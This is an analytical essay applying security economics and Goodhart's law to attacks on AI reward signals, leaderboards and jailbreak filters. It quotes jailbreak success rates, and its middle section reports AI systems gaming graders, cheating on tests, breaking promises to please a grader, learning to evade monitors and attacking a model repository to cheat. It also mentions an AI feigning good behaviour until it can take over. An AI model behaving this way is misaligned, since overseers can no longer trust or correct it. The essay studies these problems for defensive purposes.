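# Do attackers' costs and gains limit the damage they do to AI reward signals and safeguards?

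## What an AI proxy is, who attacks it, and what the cost-benefit bound claims

Security economics is the study of how costs and incentives shape attacks on computer systems and the defence against them. Much of it assumes that attackers are rational and so spend no more on an attack than they expect to gain from it. A bank or a software vendor therefore doesn't need a perfect defence, only one that makes an attack cost more than it brings in. Companies that build AI systems also face attackers, who often target a measurement such as a score, a user rating or a classifier's verdict. It is not obvious whether these attackers' costs and gains also limit the harm they do.

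### Three proxies

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that a designer wants and cannot measure directly. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives some everyday ones: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passed unit tests for working code. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the idea as a difference. For a prompt x and an output y, let r\*(x, y) be the output's true value to the developer, which nobody observes, and let r̃(x, y) be the score that training uses. The proxy gap is then

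Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

The gap between r̃ and r\* does harm when they rank outputs differently. Some outputs then have a high score but a low true value, and anyone who searches for high scores may find them. A gap of the same size for every output would do no harm, since the best output would still get the best score.

Reward models are the standard example. Developers show people pairs of answers from a chatbot, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a second neural network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to maximise that network's score, which serves as its reward signal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can push this. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000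 pairs of answers, and on those labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a language model against one of the proxies, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score went on climbing. Under reinforcement learning the gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d is a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and α and β are fitted constants. Whatever their values, the β term wins in the end. It was smaller for larger reward models, so a better proxy holds up for longer.

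A public chatbot leaderboard is a more exposed proxy, because anyone with a browser can vote on it. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then ranks the models by these votes, which stand in for quality.

The last example is a filter that screens dangerous requests. The company wants nobody to get help with, say, a chemical weapon, but the filter can only measure whether text resembles the requests that its trainers labelled as dangerous, and a rephrased request may not. Filters are one of a model's safeguards, which also include monitoring and refusal training (teaching the model itself to decline). A jailbreak is a prompt built to get around these safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds on a request about chemical weapons at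 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, an attacker who made fifty independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a provider may close the account and some prompts fail however often one repeats them, but the cost of each attempt clearly still matters.

### Goodhart's law and its adversarial form

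The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once an authority leans on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, split this into four mechanisms:

- In regressional Goodhart, picking the highest score also picks the largest measurement errors in its favour.
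- In extremal Goodhart, pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into territory where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- In causal Goodhart, the designer changes the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades.
- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent, with goals different from the designer's, breaks the link between proxy and goal.

Gao and colleagues put the fall in their gold scores down mainly to the extremal mechanism, which needs no enemy at all.

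The adversarial mechanism requires an attacker. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of basketball scouts who choose players by height. Aspiring professionals may lie about their height, which they had no reason to do until the scouts began to rely on it. So the attacker must have a goal of his own, some idea of what the designer measures, and a way to influence either the measurement or the things measured. An attacker can influence a leaderboard very directly. Manheim's later post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* lists false reviews among the ways to attack a rating system, along with the less conspicuous method of discouraging reviews from the people likely to be most or least satisfied.

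Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In the cobra effect, the designer creates the attacker's motive by paying for the metric. The name comes from a perhaps apocryphal story from colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In adversarial misalignment, the attacker already has his own aims and acts on what he expects the designer to select. In Manheim and Garrabrant's small model of this second form, the designer's metric is M_R = G_R + X, the designer's goal plus an error X. The attacker knows this and selects for M_A = G_A · X, his own goal multiplied by the same error.

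Suppose that G_R is the quality of an answer on a leaderboard, X is its charm, which wins votes regardless of quality, and G_A is how warmly it speaks of the attacker's product. The attacker fills the pool with answers for which G_A · X is high. Some are charming answers that praise the product, and others are off-putting answers that criticise it, for which G_A and X are both negative. Voters then reject the off-putting answers, so mostly praise remains. If X averages zero, the attacker's metric has no correlation with his goal across the whole pool. The designer's own selection by votes produces the correlation, so the attacker needs to supply only a weak push.

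### The spending cap and the damage cap

An attacker with a goal has something to gain, and usually he also has bills to pay. That is the opening for economics. Call an exploit any reusable way to make a proxy or system give the attacker what he wants, and let

- C, the cost to break, be what he must spend to obtain a working exploit;
- V, the exploit value, be what it is worth to him over all its uses;
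- L, the defender's loss, be the harm a successful attack does to the system's owner, its users and society.

The cost-benefit bound consists of two claims. The first, the spending cap, is that a rational attacker spends at most V, so he buys or builds the exploit only if C is no greater than V. The second, the damage cap, is that the spending cap limits the defender's loss.

The spending cap is close to a definition of a rational attacker. People misjudge, but someone who regularly pays more for exploits than they return will run out of money. The damage cap concerns someone else's loss, L, which plays no part in the attacker's calculation, so the cap follows only with added premises that tie L to V.

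Copper theft shows that a cap on an attacker's spending does not cap the damage. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, points out that a thief who takes the wire from a railway signalling system may earn only a little cash, while the repair costs tens of thousands and the disruption affects thousands of people. Suppose the wire sells for £50 and the repair costs £20,000. The spending cap holds, since no sensible thief would spend more than £50 on bolt cutters and petrol, but the railway still loses £20,000.

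The externality ratio, r = L / V, is the loss to others per pound or dollar that the attacker gains, which is 400 in the example. Since L = rV, a limit on V limits L only if r is also limited. Anderson and colleagues found that criminals' revenue from ordinary computer crime is well below their victims' direct losses, so r is already above one. They count indirect losses separately, such as the business a bank loses when customers stop trusting online payments, and these raise r further.

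The spending cap is still useful, because raising the attacker's cost C above the gain V stops attackers who seek profit. If a £500 fence raises the thief's costs to £60, he stays at home and the railway saves £20,000. But when C stays below V, the attacker's modest gain doesn't limit the defender's loss.

### Outside attackers and the model in training

So far the attacker has been an outsider with a budget, but a reward model also faces pressure from the model being trained against it. Writers on Goodhart's law tend to call both cases "adversarial". Garrabrant's post includes an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to take over. Gao and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart as active manipulation of the proxy by the trained model, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do. A cost-benefit argument, however, has to treat the two cases separately.

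A bound based on an attacker's budget does not apply to a model under optimisation, because the model spends nothing of its own on searching. The developer buys the computing power, runs the attempts and reinforces whichever ones scored well, including any that scored well for bad reasons. The closest equivalent to an attacker's costs is a penalty that the developer writes into the objective. A common one lowers the model's score as it drifts from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked like stopping the training early, with no measurable gain in true quality for a given amount of drift, though they warned that this could depend on their settings. Developers can also penalise violations that a monitor detects. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) shows that optimisation then favours breaking a rule whenever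 the expected reward for doing so, after penalties, exceeds the reward for keeping it. This resembles the thief's calculation, except that more training can itself lower the expected penalty by making the model better at evading the monitor.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, argues that a powerful AI system will exploit the helper systems that many safety plans use to train or check it. When a helper supplies the reward, exploiting it is part of the training objective. The essay describes protection from outsiders as challenging but solvable, for instance by training on a network cut off from the internet. Helpers can't be isolated from the main system in this way because they must interact with it to judge it, so the essay calls the threat "internal, not external". FAR.AI's estimates, which it acknowledged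 were subjective, were a 20% chance that the robustness problem would be solved before transformative AI arrives, 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it would never be solved. By "solved", it meant only that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

Later events have mostly supported the diagnosis. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's excessive mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, that signal tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers outside that personality. No attacker was involved, and the harm was some embarrassment.

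In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that omitted safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each snapshot on invented documents about the grader, the process that scores the model's outputs. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise 87% of the time after training on the first set and 9% after training on the second. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. These rates do not carry over to released products, because the run omitted safety training, but the widening gap suggests that reinforcement learning itself made the model more inclined to do what it believed the grader rewards. Rogero's survey also covers the July 2026 episode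 in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

Rates of cheating now vary widely between models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that when Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. So developers can reduce cheating on known kinds of test, but there is still no general remedy. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that penalising detected cheating can teach a model to cheat undetectably. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that they delete after training. So far they have tried this only on small models with simple monitors.

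### Where the bound might fail for outsiders

The damage cap may still hold for attackers who have budgets, but there are three reasons to doubt it. The first is that automation may make attacks cheaper. If the cost C falls, the spending cap stays the same because the gain V has not changed, but exploits that weren't worth attempting become worthwhile, and many more people can afford to try.

Ideological attackers want the damage itself, so for them V grows with L. No market price limits V, and the only limit on their spending is how much money they can raise.

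In other cases, like the copper thief's, the attacker's gain is unrelated to the loss. For example, someone might find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain, and post it on a forum to impress the other members. V is a little prestige and C is perhaps a few evenings' work, while L depends on who reads the forum.

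## Theory: how much a profit-seeking attacker will spend

The spending cap is useful only to a defender who can estimate V, what an exploit is worth to the attacker. The method for doing so comes from the economics of ordinary crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people turn to crime when it pays better than whatever else they could do with their time and money. Let Y be an offender's income from an offence, p the chance that a court convicts him and f the punishment, converted into money. The offence is then worth

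EU = p U(Y − f) + (1 − p) U(Y),

where U measures the satisfaction he gets from a sum of money. Y includes "psychic" income, so a thrill counts too. He commits the offence if EU is higher than the satisfaction he could get from his best alternative.

For someone indifferent to risk, the formula simplifies to Y − pf. A burglar who expects to take $1,000 and faces a 5% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $10,000 comes out $500 ahead on average, and he will burgle if legal work would earn him less than that in the same time. A 10% rise in p deters him as much as a 10% rise in f. Becker mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the certainty of conviction matters more than the severity of the sentence. In this model, that is true only if offenders enjoy risk.

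Becker counts the victim's loss separately, as part of the net damage to society, which is the harm done minus the offenders' gain. In one case he describes, thieves compete freely and keep putting time, tools and risk into theft until these cost them about as much as the victims lose. That is plausible for stolen cash, where the thief gains what the victim loses, but not for the railway's copper wire.

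### One exploit, many victims

Becker's burglar has to break into each house separately, whereas someone who finds an unreported flaw in widely used software can use the same exploit on one organisation after another. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out what such an exploit is worth to an outsider who wants money. They excluded terrorists and competitors, who benefit from the damage itself.

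Their serial thief robs one victim at a time. Each attempt has a chance s of bringing in loot ℓ, and a chance p of a conviction that costs him f. So an attempt is worth sℓ − pf on average. Each attempt also has a chance x of exposing the exploit, after which the vendor patches the flaw and the spree ends. If that doesn't happen, the thief is back where he started, with a working exploit and plenty of victims left. The value of the exploit is therefore

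V = (sℓ − pf) + (1 − x)V,

which gives

V = (sℓ − pf) / x.

Suppose the loot is $1,000, half of all attempts succeed, the expected fine pf is $50, and each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing the exploit. An attempt is then worth $500 − $50 = $450. The exploit lasts 100 attempts on average, so its value V is $45,000, which is the most a rational thief would pay for it.

Defenders can lower this figure in several ways. Doubling the chance of exposure to 2% halves V to $22,500. Halving the chance of success instead lowers it to $20,000, because the expected loot falls while the expected fine stays the same. Doubling the expected fine lowers V only to $40,000. Even if the attacker lives in a country that won't prosecute him, defenders can still halve the value of his exploit by getting better at noticing how he breaks in.

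Real victims differ, and a sensible thief starts with the most attractive. He continues as long as the next theft has a positive expected profit. A firm low on his list has a good chance of not being reached before the spree ends. Schechter and Smith argue that a reputation for sharing information about attacks moves a firm down the list, because robbing such a firm puts the thief's later thefts at risk. They also warn against relying on off-the-shelf detection tools, which a thief can obtain and practise against.

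Their other thief automates the attack and hits as many targets as he can before anyone can write and install a patch. Exposure no longer limits him. Instead, each extra target adds a small risk m that he loses everything, for example because the police trace him and recover the loot. With n equal targets, the attack is worth

V = (1 − nm) × nℓ.

As he adds targets, the first factor falls and the second rises, and his expected gain is highest at about n = 1/(2m). If each target holds $1,000 and adds a risk of 0.1%, he attacks about 500 of them and has an even chance of getting away with $500,000, for an expected gain of $250,000. If the added risk is only 0.01%, he attacks about 5,000 and his expected gain is $2.5 million.

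So m matters a great deal, and it is low when every target has the same defences. An attack that gets past one copy of a detection system will probably get past the next thousand. Schechter and Smith contrast this with animal species, whose members vary in their defences and so do not all succumb to the same threat. Automation also has drawbacks for the thief. His program must recognise valuable data without his help, it relies on the same assumptions about every victim, and many break-ins are harder to hide than a few.

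Both calculations lead to Schechter and Smith's main warning, that a firm can learn almost nothing from the value of its own loot about whether somebody will develop an exploit. If a firm holds $1,000 worth of loot and runs a program that would cost $10,000 to break, a thief can still profit from breaking it, because he can steal from every organisation that runs the program. The total is $45,000 for the serial thief and $250,000 for the parallel one. Comparing the firm's own loot with the cost of an attack does work against insiders, who typically commit a single crime against a single target.

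### Reuse and sharing in AI models

An AI model with millions of users is a packaged product of this kind. All its users send requests to the same model behind the same filters, so a prompt that gets past the filters from one account will probably get past them from another. The "loot" is the value of a forbidden answer to the person who asked for it, and x is the chance that a request leads the provider to notice the method and block it. Even if each answer is worth little, the provider has to compare the cost of finding a jailbreak with its total value across all requests and users.

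A jailbreak is also easier to pass on than most burglar's tools, because it may be only text. The chapter *Economics* in Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* explains that copying information costs almost nothing, and that competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of producing one more copy. Suppose a jailbreak costs $2,000 to find and 10,000 people would each value it at $5. None of them would look for it alone, but a seller who charged each of them $1 would take in $10,000, and a hobbyist might find it for fun and give it away. Once the jailbreak is public, C is close to zero for everyone else, so the spending cap rules out almost nobody.

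Free copying can also help the defender. If rival sellers or hobbyists drive the price to zero, a profit-seeker who spent $2,000 finding a jailbreak may never get his money back, and if he foresees this he won't start. The V that limits his spending includes only the value he can collect. Free copying therefore weakens the commercial motive for finding exploits, although it also removes the cost of using them.

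If each use of an exploit has a 1% chance of exposing it, the exploit lasts for 100 uses on average, whether one person makes them all or a hundred people make one each, so sharing does not by itself increase the total. The total grows when the repair is slow, because thousands of people can use the exploit between its exposure and the fix. The provider of a hosted chatbot can change the model or the filter for everybody at once if it knows how to fix the problem, whereas the software vendors of 2003 had to wait for each customer to install a patch.

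Developers cannot make such a repair to models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. They can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies people already have. Exposure no longer leads to a fix for those copies, so x is in effect zero and the serial thief's formula puts no limit on V. In practice, V stops growing when people run out of uses for the exploit or move on to a better model.

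### What the defender should spend

A defender who knows roughly what attackers would spend still has to choose a budget. The best-known answer comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They considered a firm that would lose λ in a breach, faces an attack with probability t, and has a vulnerability v, the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no protection. If it spends z, the chance of success falls to S(z, v). The firm then chooses z to maximise

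(v − S(z, v)) tλ − z,

the reduction in its expected loss minus the cost of achieving it. It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

One of their examples takes S = v / (1 + z/100,000). Suppose an attack is certain, it would always succeed against an unprotected system, and a breach costs $400,000. If the firm spends $100,000, the chance of a breach falls to a half, and its total expected cost is $300,000. If it spends $300,000, the chance falls to a quarter, but the total is $400,000, the same as if it had spent nothing. The best budget is $100,000, a quarter of the expected loss without the investment. Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of S, the best budget is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of that loss.

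People often repeat the 37% figure without its conditions. Gordon and Loeb assume a firm that is indifferent to risk, makes a single decision, and faces one threat whose probability never changes. The firm already has some security in place, so new measures carry no fixed costs. Indifference to risk makes sense only if the loss is modest, and Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for catastrophic losses or public assets. They also exclude cases where one investment protects several sets of information with correlated risks. An AI company that protects a single model for millions of users, some of whom might seek help with a weapon, meets few of these conditions. λ includes only the firm's own loss, so a company that follows the rule leaves out harm to outsiders unless the law makes it pay for that harm.

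The 37% ceiling does not hold in every case that meets Gordon and Loeb's conditions. Willemson (2006), in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed cases that satisfy all of them and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed a minor smoothness condition, the figure came arbitrarily close to 100%. In his basic examples, a large enough budget removes the threat completely, so it can be worth spending enough to remove most or all of it. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, cite later proofs that the 37% rule holds when S is log-convex in z. Roughly, this means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it.

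Ebel and Mitra's own model drops the assumption that the threat is fixed. The defender moves first and chooses how well to protect the system. The attacker sees the result and decides how many attempts, y, to make. Each attempt costs him c and succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, and he needs only one success. He therefore maximises

V [1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy.

The attacker makes no attempt if s is below 1 − e^(−c/V), because an attempt would then cost more than it brings in on average. This threshold is close to c/V when c is small compared with V.

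In one of their examples, the attacker would gain $70,000, the defender would lose $100,000, and each attempt costs $3,500. Solving the model with these figures gives the following results for different levels of protection.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attacker's spending | Chance of a breach | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $8,400 | 96% | $96,000 |
| 25% | $21,300 | 83% | $83,000 |
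| 10% | $24,800 | 53% | $53,000 |
| 4.8% | $0 | 0% | $0 |

The attacker's spending peaks at about $25,750, or 37% of his gain, when s is about 13%. Ebel and Mitra prove that the peak is always this share of the gain (1/e again, but here as a limit on the attacker's budget). So in this model a rational attacker stays well below the spending cap. Yet the defender does worst in the top row, which has the lowest spending of any row where the attacker attacks. He spends little there because breaking in is easy, so a low attack budget is not evidence of low damage.

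In the table, cutting s from 75% to 25% lowers the chance of a breach by only 13 percentage points, because the attacker responds by trying more often. Most of the benefit comes near the point where he gives up. The defender's best choice is therefore often either to spend enough to deter the attacker or to spend nothing, although an intermediate budget is sometimes best. For a system that starts with s at 50% and has the same example's protection function, Gordon and Loeb's formula gives a best budget of about $12,500. Against an attacker who responds, the best budget is about $73,000, more than the attacker could ever gain. Ebel and Mitra note that a rational defender may spend almost as much as the whole potential loss.

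The model assumes one target and one prize, but raising V can account for reuse of an exploit. If the same exploit worked on a hundred similar targets, V would be $7 million and the attacker would give up only when s fell below about 0.05%. Gray Swan recorded a 1.4% success rate per jailbreak attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons requests. By the same calculation, if attempts were independent and cost a dollar each, that rate would deter only people who valued success at less than about $71.

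### Protection that grows with the stakes

Deterrence costs more as V rises, but how much more depends on how effectively spending reduces risk. Gordon and Loeb describe this relationship with two families of functions. If V in Ebel and Mitra's example rose a thousandfold, the cost of deterrence would rise about 600-fold under the family used above. It would only quadruple under the other family, in which each extra dollar removes a constant percentage of the remaining risk. Neither family comes from measurements, so we can't tell from the model which one describes a real system.

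For a blockchain such as Bitcoin's, though, the answer follows from the design. A blockchain is a public record of payments that anonymous computers maintain together. Their owners, called miners, compete to add each new block of payments, and the winner collects a reward. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent entries in the record, and so spend the same coins twice. Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, asked what it takes to make this attack unprofitable.

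His argument has three steps. Anyone may become a miner, so miners join until their total spending on each block is about equal to the reward, R. An attacker has to outspend them for the length of the attack, which costs him some multiple b of one block's spending, or bR. For the attack not to pay, bR must exceed V, and therefore

R > V / b.

Budish's 2024 draft of *Trust at Scale* puts miners' reward in recent years at about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day. If an attack required matching the whole network's computing power for a day, that reward would deter attackers who stood to gain less than $36 million. Deterring an attacker who stood to gain $36 billion would require paying miners $36 billion every day, whether or not anyone attacked.

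The journal version, *Trust at Scale* (2025), contrasts this with security that rests on law. A bank robber has to get past the guards, but he also faces police reinforcements and prison. Because one police force and one set of courts protect many banks, each bank needs only a few guards. Bitcoin in its pure form has the equivalent of guards, but no police or courts to back them up. The proportional rule also doesn't apply to cryptography, because a code costs far less to use than to break.

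Budish's condition may overstate the cost of an attack, because a successful attacker also collects the rewards for the blocks he adds. Under idealised assumptions, these rewards repay his entire outlay, so the attack costs him nothing. The condition may also understate the cost, because Bitcoin miners use specialised machines that would lose their value if an attack destroyed confidence in the currency. Budish calculates that putting this equipment at risk could make an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive. But then security depends on the threat that the whole system will collapse, which gives anyone who wants that collapse a reason to attack. A few weeks after Budish circulated his first draft in May 2018, someone carried out an $18 million majority attack on a smaller currency, Bitcoin Gold.

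The basic condition applies to AI safeguards too. If a more capable model makes a successful jailbreak worth ten times as much, its safeguards must be ten times as costly to defeat just to deter the same people. Whether the developer's own spending must also rise tenfold depends on the proxy. A leaderboard with anonymous votes is close to Budish's case, because a false vote takes about as much effort as an honest one, so the cost of shifting a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the number of honest votes. The site can avoid this by detecting false votes, or by requiring accounts that people would not want to lose, which restores something like Becker's punishment.

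A filter is more like a lock, because the developer trains it once and then uses it in every conversation. In principle, it could cost attackers far more than it costs the developer, as good cryptography does. But cryptographers can usually say how many calculations a brute-force attack would take, whereas a filter's C is known only from what testers have had to spend to get through it.

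## Theory: why a cap on spending is not yet a cap on damage

A defender who knows what an attack costs and what success is worth to the attacker can work out how much a rational attacker will spend. But the expected loss also depends on L, the harm that a successful attack does. A few lines of algebra show that spending and expected loss are only loosely connected.

### From spending to expected loss

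Let the attacker choose an amount of effort, e, where each unit costs him c. A unit might be an hour of work, some computing time or one attempt at a jailbreak. His chance of success is p(e), which is zero if he makes no effort. If he cares only about the average result, he maximises

V p(e) − c e.

V covers every use of the exploit, as in Schechter and Smith's calculations. He can always stay out and get zero, so he never chooses an effort that leaves him worse off than that. His spending therefore satisfies

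c e ≤ V p(e) ≤ V,

which is the spending cap. The defender's expected loss is L p(e), or r V p(e), because r is L divided by V. Multiplying the line above by r gives

r c e ≤ expected loss ≤ r V.

The expected loss is thus at least r times what the attacker spends, but his spending doesn't limit how large the loss can be. The upper limit is rV, which is just another way of writing L, so the defender learns something new from it only if there is separate evidence about r and V.

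For example, suppose p(e) = 1 − exp(−e), so each extra unit of effort removes the same percentage of the remaining chance of failure. Suppose also that success is worth V = $10,000 to the attacker and costs the defender L = $1,000,000, so r = 100. If c is below V, the attacker's best effort is ln(V/c), and he succeeds with probability 1 − c/V. Otherwise, his best effort is zero.

| Cost per unit of effort | Attacker's spending | Chance of success | Expected loss |
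|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| $5,000 | $3,466 | 50% | $500,000 |
| $1,000 | $2,303 | 90% | $900,000 |
| $100 | $461 | 99% | $990,000 |
| $10 | $69 | 99.9% | $999,000 |

Spending peaks at about $3,679, or 37% of V, when a unit of effort costs that same amount. Ebel and Mitra found the same peak, and in their model too, spending falls and losses rise as attacks get easier beyond that point. In the last row, the lower bound on the loss is only about $6,900, while the actual loss is almost at the $1 million maximum.

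A ratio of 100 is not extreme. The term "externality ratio" comes from *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012), which estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Because the costs cover only the United States, the worldwide ratio was presumably higher. Another version of the abstract, by Reiley and Rao, puts spam's ratio at three times that of car theft.

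### What a damage cap needs

If there are many attackers and the losses they cause add up, the total expected loss is at most the largest r multiplied by the sum of all their Vs. This gives a useful cap on damage if both quantities have known limits. Suppose an AI company gives away $100,000 of free credits, and people open fake accounts to collect them. Each dollar that a cheat gains costs the company about a dollar, so r is close to one. The cheats together can't gain more than $100,000, so the company can't lose much more than that, however clever they are.

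Without limits on r and total V, the defender has to keep the cost of an attack above its value for every potential attacker. In the example, c must therefore be at least $10,000. More generally, when effort has diminishing returns, c must be at least V p′(0), where p′(0) is the rate at which the first bit of effort raises the chance of success.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) works out when testing and patching will eventually remove every attack that works. Suppose 1,000 attacks are possible, and each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given one that still works. Then about 1,150 rounds are enough to close all of them with 99% probability, provided every repair works and no later update undoes it. However, longer conversations and new tools keep adding possible attacks. If the list grows forever, the defender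 eventually closes each attack on it, but some attack may still be open at any given moment.

Another approach is to make attacks expensive. *Security Without Detection* (2025) evaluates a defence for small networked devices that makes anyone who needs repeated access spend computing, time and bandwidth. Even under its most pessimistic assumptions, the attacker pays over 100 times as much as the defender. According to the paper, that is enough to deter people who value the target at less than $10,000. But the ratio alone doesn't show whether an attack is worthwhile, because an attacker compares his costs with his own gain, not with the defender's costs. The paper also excludes attacks that need only one attempt and attacks by governments whose extra costs are close to zero.

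An attacker who finds one route too expensive may also take another. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models attackers and defenders who both invest in AI. In the model, a defender can make complicated attacks unprofitable by connecting warning signs from different parts of a network. If the prize is very large compared with the cost of changing tactics, the attacker switches to a simpler, less potent method instead of giving up. Bono also argues, outside the formal model, that one firm's defences send some attackers to other firms, so the firm's own loss falls by more than society's does.

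### Cheap attacks

The damage cap weakens as c falls towards zero. In the example, the attacker's spending, c ln(V/c), approaches zero, while the chance of success, 1 − c/V, approaches one and the expected loss approaches L.

For a defender who tries to block attacks, *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives nearly the same threshold as Ebel and Mitra. An attack is worth launching if its chance of getting through exceeds c/V, where c is the cost of the attack and V is what the attacker gains if it succeeds. If V is $10,000, the defender has to block 90% of attacks that cost $1,000 each to make them not worth launching, but 99.9% of attacks that cost $10.

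Speed of repair matters as well, and Majumdar and Chavan include it. In their model the attacker and the defender race to find the same flaw. The defender finds it at a rate m per day and, if the attacker gets there first, repairs the damage at a rate μ per day. Access is worth v per day to the attacker, and each unit of effort costs c and adds k to his own daily rate of discovery. He stays out if

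m μ ≥ v k / c.

Suppose that access is worth $1,000 a day to an attacker, and that each unit of effort costs $1,000 and adds 0.1 to the attacker's daily rate of finding the flaw. A defender who takes an average of five days to find the flaw and two days to repair a break-in has daily rates of 0.2 and 0.5. Their product, 0.1, is just enough to deter the attacker. If automation cuts the cost of a unit of effort to $10, the product must be 100 times larger. The defender could achieve this by finding flaws in an average of twelve hours and repairing break-ins in about five. If the defender changes nothing, an attacker who spends $180 will find the flaw first 90% of the time.

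Full deterrence may also stop being worth its price. For a given speed of repair, Majumdar and Chavan calculate the most a defender should pay per unit of discovery rate to deter the attacker completely. This maximum is proportional to c and also rises with the defender's own loss. When attacks become 100 times cheaper, the defender therefore needs 100 times the discovery rate but can justify paying only a hundredth as much for each unit.

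### Attackers who value the harm

If a hostile attacker values each dollar of damage at b dollars, he maximises

(V + bL) p(e) − c e,

and the most he will spend rises from V to V + bL. In the example, a cost of $20,000 per unit of effort kept the profit-seeker away. Someone who also values a tenth of the damage has a limit of $110,000. He spends about $34,000, succeeds 82% of the time and causes an expected loss of about $818,000. He doesn't even need to be that hostile. At this cost, an attack becomes worthwhile for anyone who values the harm at more than one cent per dollar.

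If we count his satisfaction as part of his gain, the ratio of loss to gain becomes L / (V + bL), which can never exceed 1/b, however large L is. If b = 0.1, the ratio is at most 10. A limited ratio does not protect against a hostile attacker, because his gain grows with the damage. To estimate his limit, the defender has to start from the worst harm the system could do.

### Gains unrelated to losses

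When gain and loss are unrelated, as they were for the copper thief, r = L / V has no upper limit, because L can grow while V and the attacker's effort stay the same. Suppose two people each value a jailbreak at $50 and pay $5 per unit of effort to look for one. Each spends about $11.50 and succeeds 90% of the time. If one of them gets a rude poem, r is close to zero, but if the other publishes a method that somebody uses to cause $50 million of damage, r is a million.

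Proxies make such gaps more likely because they omit features relevant to the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that optimisation will do arbitrarily large damage to those features for arbitrarily small gains in the score. It considers this a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat a proxy score as the goal plus an error. They show that whether the goal keeps rising with the score depends on how the error is distributed and how it relates to the goal. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising on average. With variances of 4 for the goal and 1 for the error, it rises by about 0.8 for each extra point of score. In another example, extreme errors are much more common than extreme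 values of the goal, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected value of the goal then falls towards zero, its minimum, as the score rises.

So pressure on a proxy doesn't necessarily do harm, and knowing that a proxy is imperfect isn't enough to determine r. Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they didn't consider a malicious player. An attacker can search for cases in which the error is large and the goal suffers, instead of drawing cases at random.

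Human ratings are a more direct example. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a developer who trains a model on the preferences of a group of people, any of whom may misreport. They prove that for one existing training method, a single rater who misreports can in the worst case make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their construction, this rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains great influence over the model by exaggerating a preference about a feature that no one, including him, cares about.

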